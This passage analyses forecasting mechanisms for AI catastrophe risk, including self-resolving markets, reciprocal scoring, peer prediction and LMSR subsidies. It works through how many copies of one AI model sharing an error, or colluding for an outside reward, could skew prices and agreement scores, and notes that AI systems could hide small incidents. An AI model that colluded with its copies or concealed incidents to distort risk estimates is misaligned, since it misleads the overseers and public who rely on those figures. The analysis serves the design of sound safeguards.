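Suppose the true risk is 10%, but every copy of one AI model believes it is 2%. A self-resolving market opens at 10%, the first copy moves it to 2%, and the final copy leaves it there. With b at $100, the first copy earns $5.13. If a human who knew the true risk moved the price back to 10%, and a copy then returned it to 2% and the market closed, the human would lose $5.13. In an ordinary market on a survivable event, the first copy's trade would lose $8.43 on average.

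Copies can profit from lowering the price even when humans also trade. Suppose humans always return the price to 10% and copies always push it to 2%. Lowering the price is profitable if the chance that the final trader is a copy exceeds about 62%. An operator who wanted a low price could therefore make money by adding many copies to the market.

The copies' errors could well be this similar. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested copies of several models in the cooperative card game Hanabi, where they had to judge what their teammates knew. Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 were all wrong together 66% more often than the difficulty of the cases and the model's accuracy would explain. Copies of GPT-5.4-mini were not. The excess was larger for more accurate models, so using a better model might not reduce it.

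Copies also weaken one of reciprocal scoring's safeguards. A forecaster who finds an obscure but important document might ignore it if the other team seems unlikely to have seen it. Karger and colleagues calculate that if each of 50 people on that team has an independent 10% chance of finding the document, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But 50 copies that run the same searches would either all find it or all miss it, so the chance that they all miss it is 90%.

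Researchers have already used peer prediction, a related method, with language models. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) score an answer by how much it helps another model predict what other participants will say. They used these scores to retrain a model they had deliberately made deceptive, and it recovered most of its lost truthfulness. The scoring model was about a sixtieth the size of the retrained model.

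But the method can reward a shared mistake. Suppose the scoring model assigns a 50% probability to a participant calling AI risk low, and raises it to 95% after a copy of that participant gives the same answer. If the participant then calls the risk low, the copy scores ln(0.95/0.5), or 0.64, whether or not the risk is low.

Qiu and colleagues prove that a participant can't gain by lying if the others are honest. This result doesn't protect against agents that lie together for an outside reward, or agents that honestly believe something false. When participants start from different beliefs, the proof also requires a large and varied pool, which a thousand copies of one model would not provide.

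Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that a sponsor could put trusted people at the end of a self-resolving market. This would make it harder for copies of a model to reward each other, as long as the trusted people didn't consult that model. But the earlier traders would then be predicting the judgments of a few known people, and an AI company that wanted a low figure could concentrate on persuading them.

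### What a larger subsidy can do

A sponsor can make an LMSR market harder to manipulate by increasing b. The table shows the effect on a market that correctly prices the risk at 10%. In the third column, a manipulator gains $100 for each percentage point the price falls, and stops when lowering it further would cost more than they would gain.

| b | Expected cost of pushing the price to 2% | Where the manipulator stops | Sponsor's greatest possible loss |
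|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $843 | 5.1% | $23,026 |
| $100,000 | $8,430 | 9.2% | $230,259 |
| $1 million | $84,302 | 9.9% | $2.3 million |

Correcting the price and doing research both become more profitable by the same factor. A study worth $145 to a trader when b is $10,000 is worth $1,450 when b is $100,000, so more people could afford to do one.

None of this makes money useful after extinction or shortens the wait for a payout. With b at $100,000, traders who place no value on money after extinction could push the price from 10% towards zero, making it meaningless, and collect up to $10,536 from the sponsor if humanity survived.

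The money would do more good in a near-miss contract, where either side can collect. But a larger b proportionally increases the reward for causing the accident. The sponsor could spend part of the money on a varied panel to estimate how often a near miss would become a catastrophe, which the contract doesn't measure.

| Design | Distortion it reduces | Distortion that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Near-miss contracts | Optimists go unpunished and winners can't collect | The link to catastrophe is a guess, and people or AI systems can hide or avoid small incidents |
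| Up-front bets | The pessimist can't collect after a catastrophe | Default, cheaper loans and bets made for publicity |
| Refuge tickets | The asset is worthless before the end | The price depends on how much buyers value survival and omits disasters that refuges can't withstand |
| Insurance and bonds | Small stakes give people little reason to study the risk | Prices include payment for bearing risk and omit losses above the limit |
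| Scoring by agreement | Forecasters must wait for the event and survive it | Shared errors and collusion, especially among copies of one model |
| Larger subsidies | Manipulation is cheap and research doesn't pay | Money is still worthless after extinction, and traders still have to wait |
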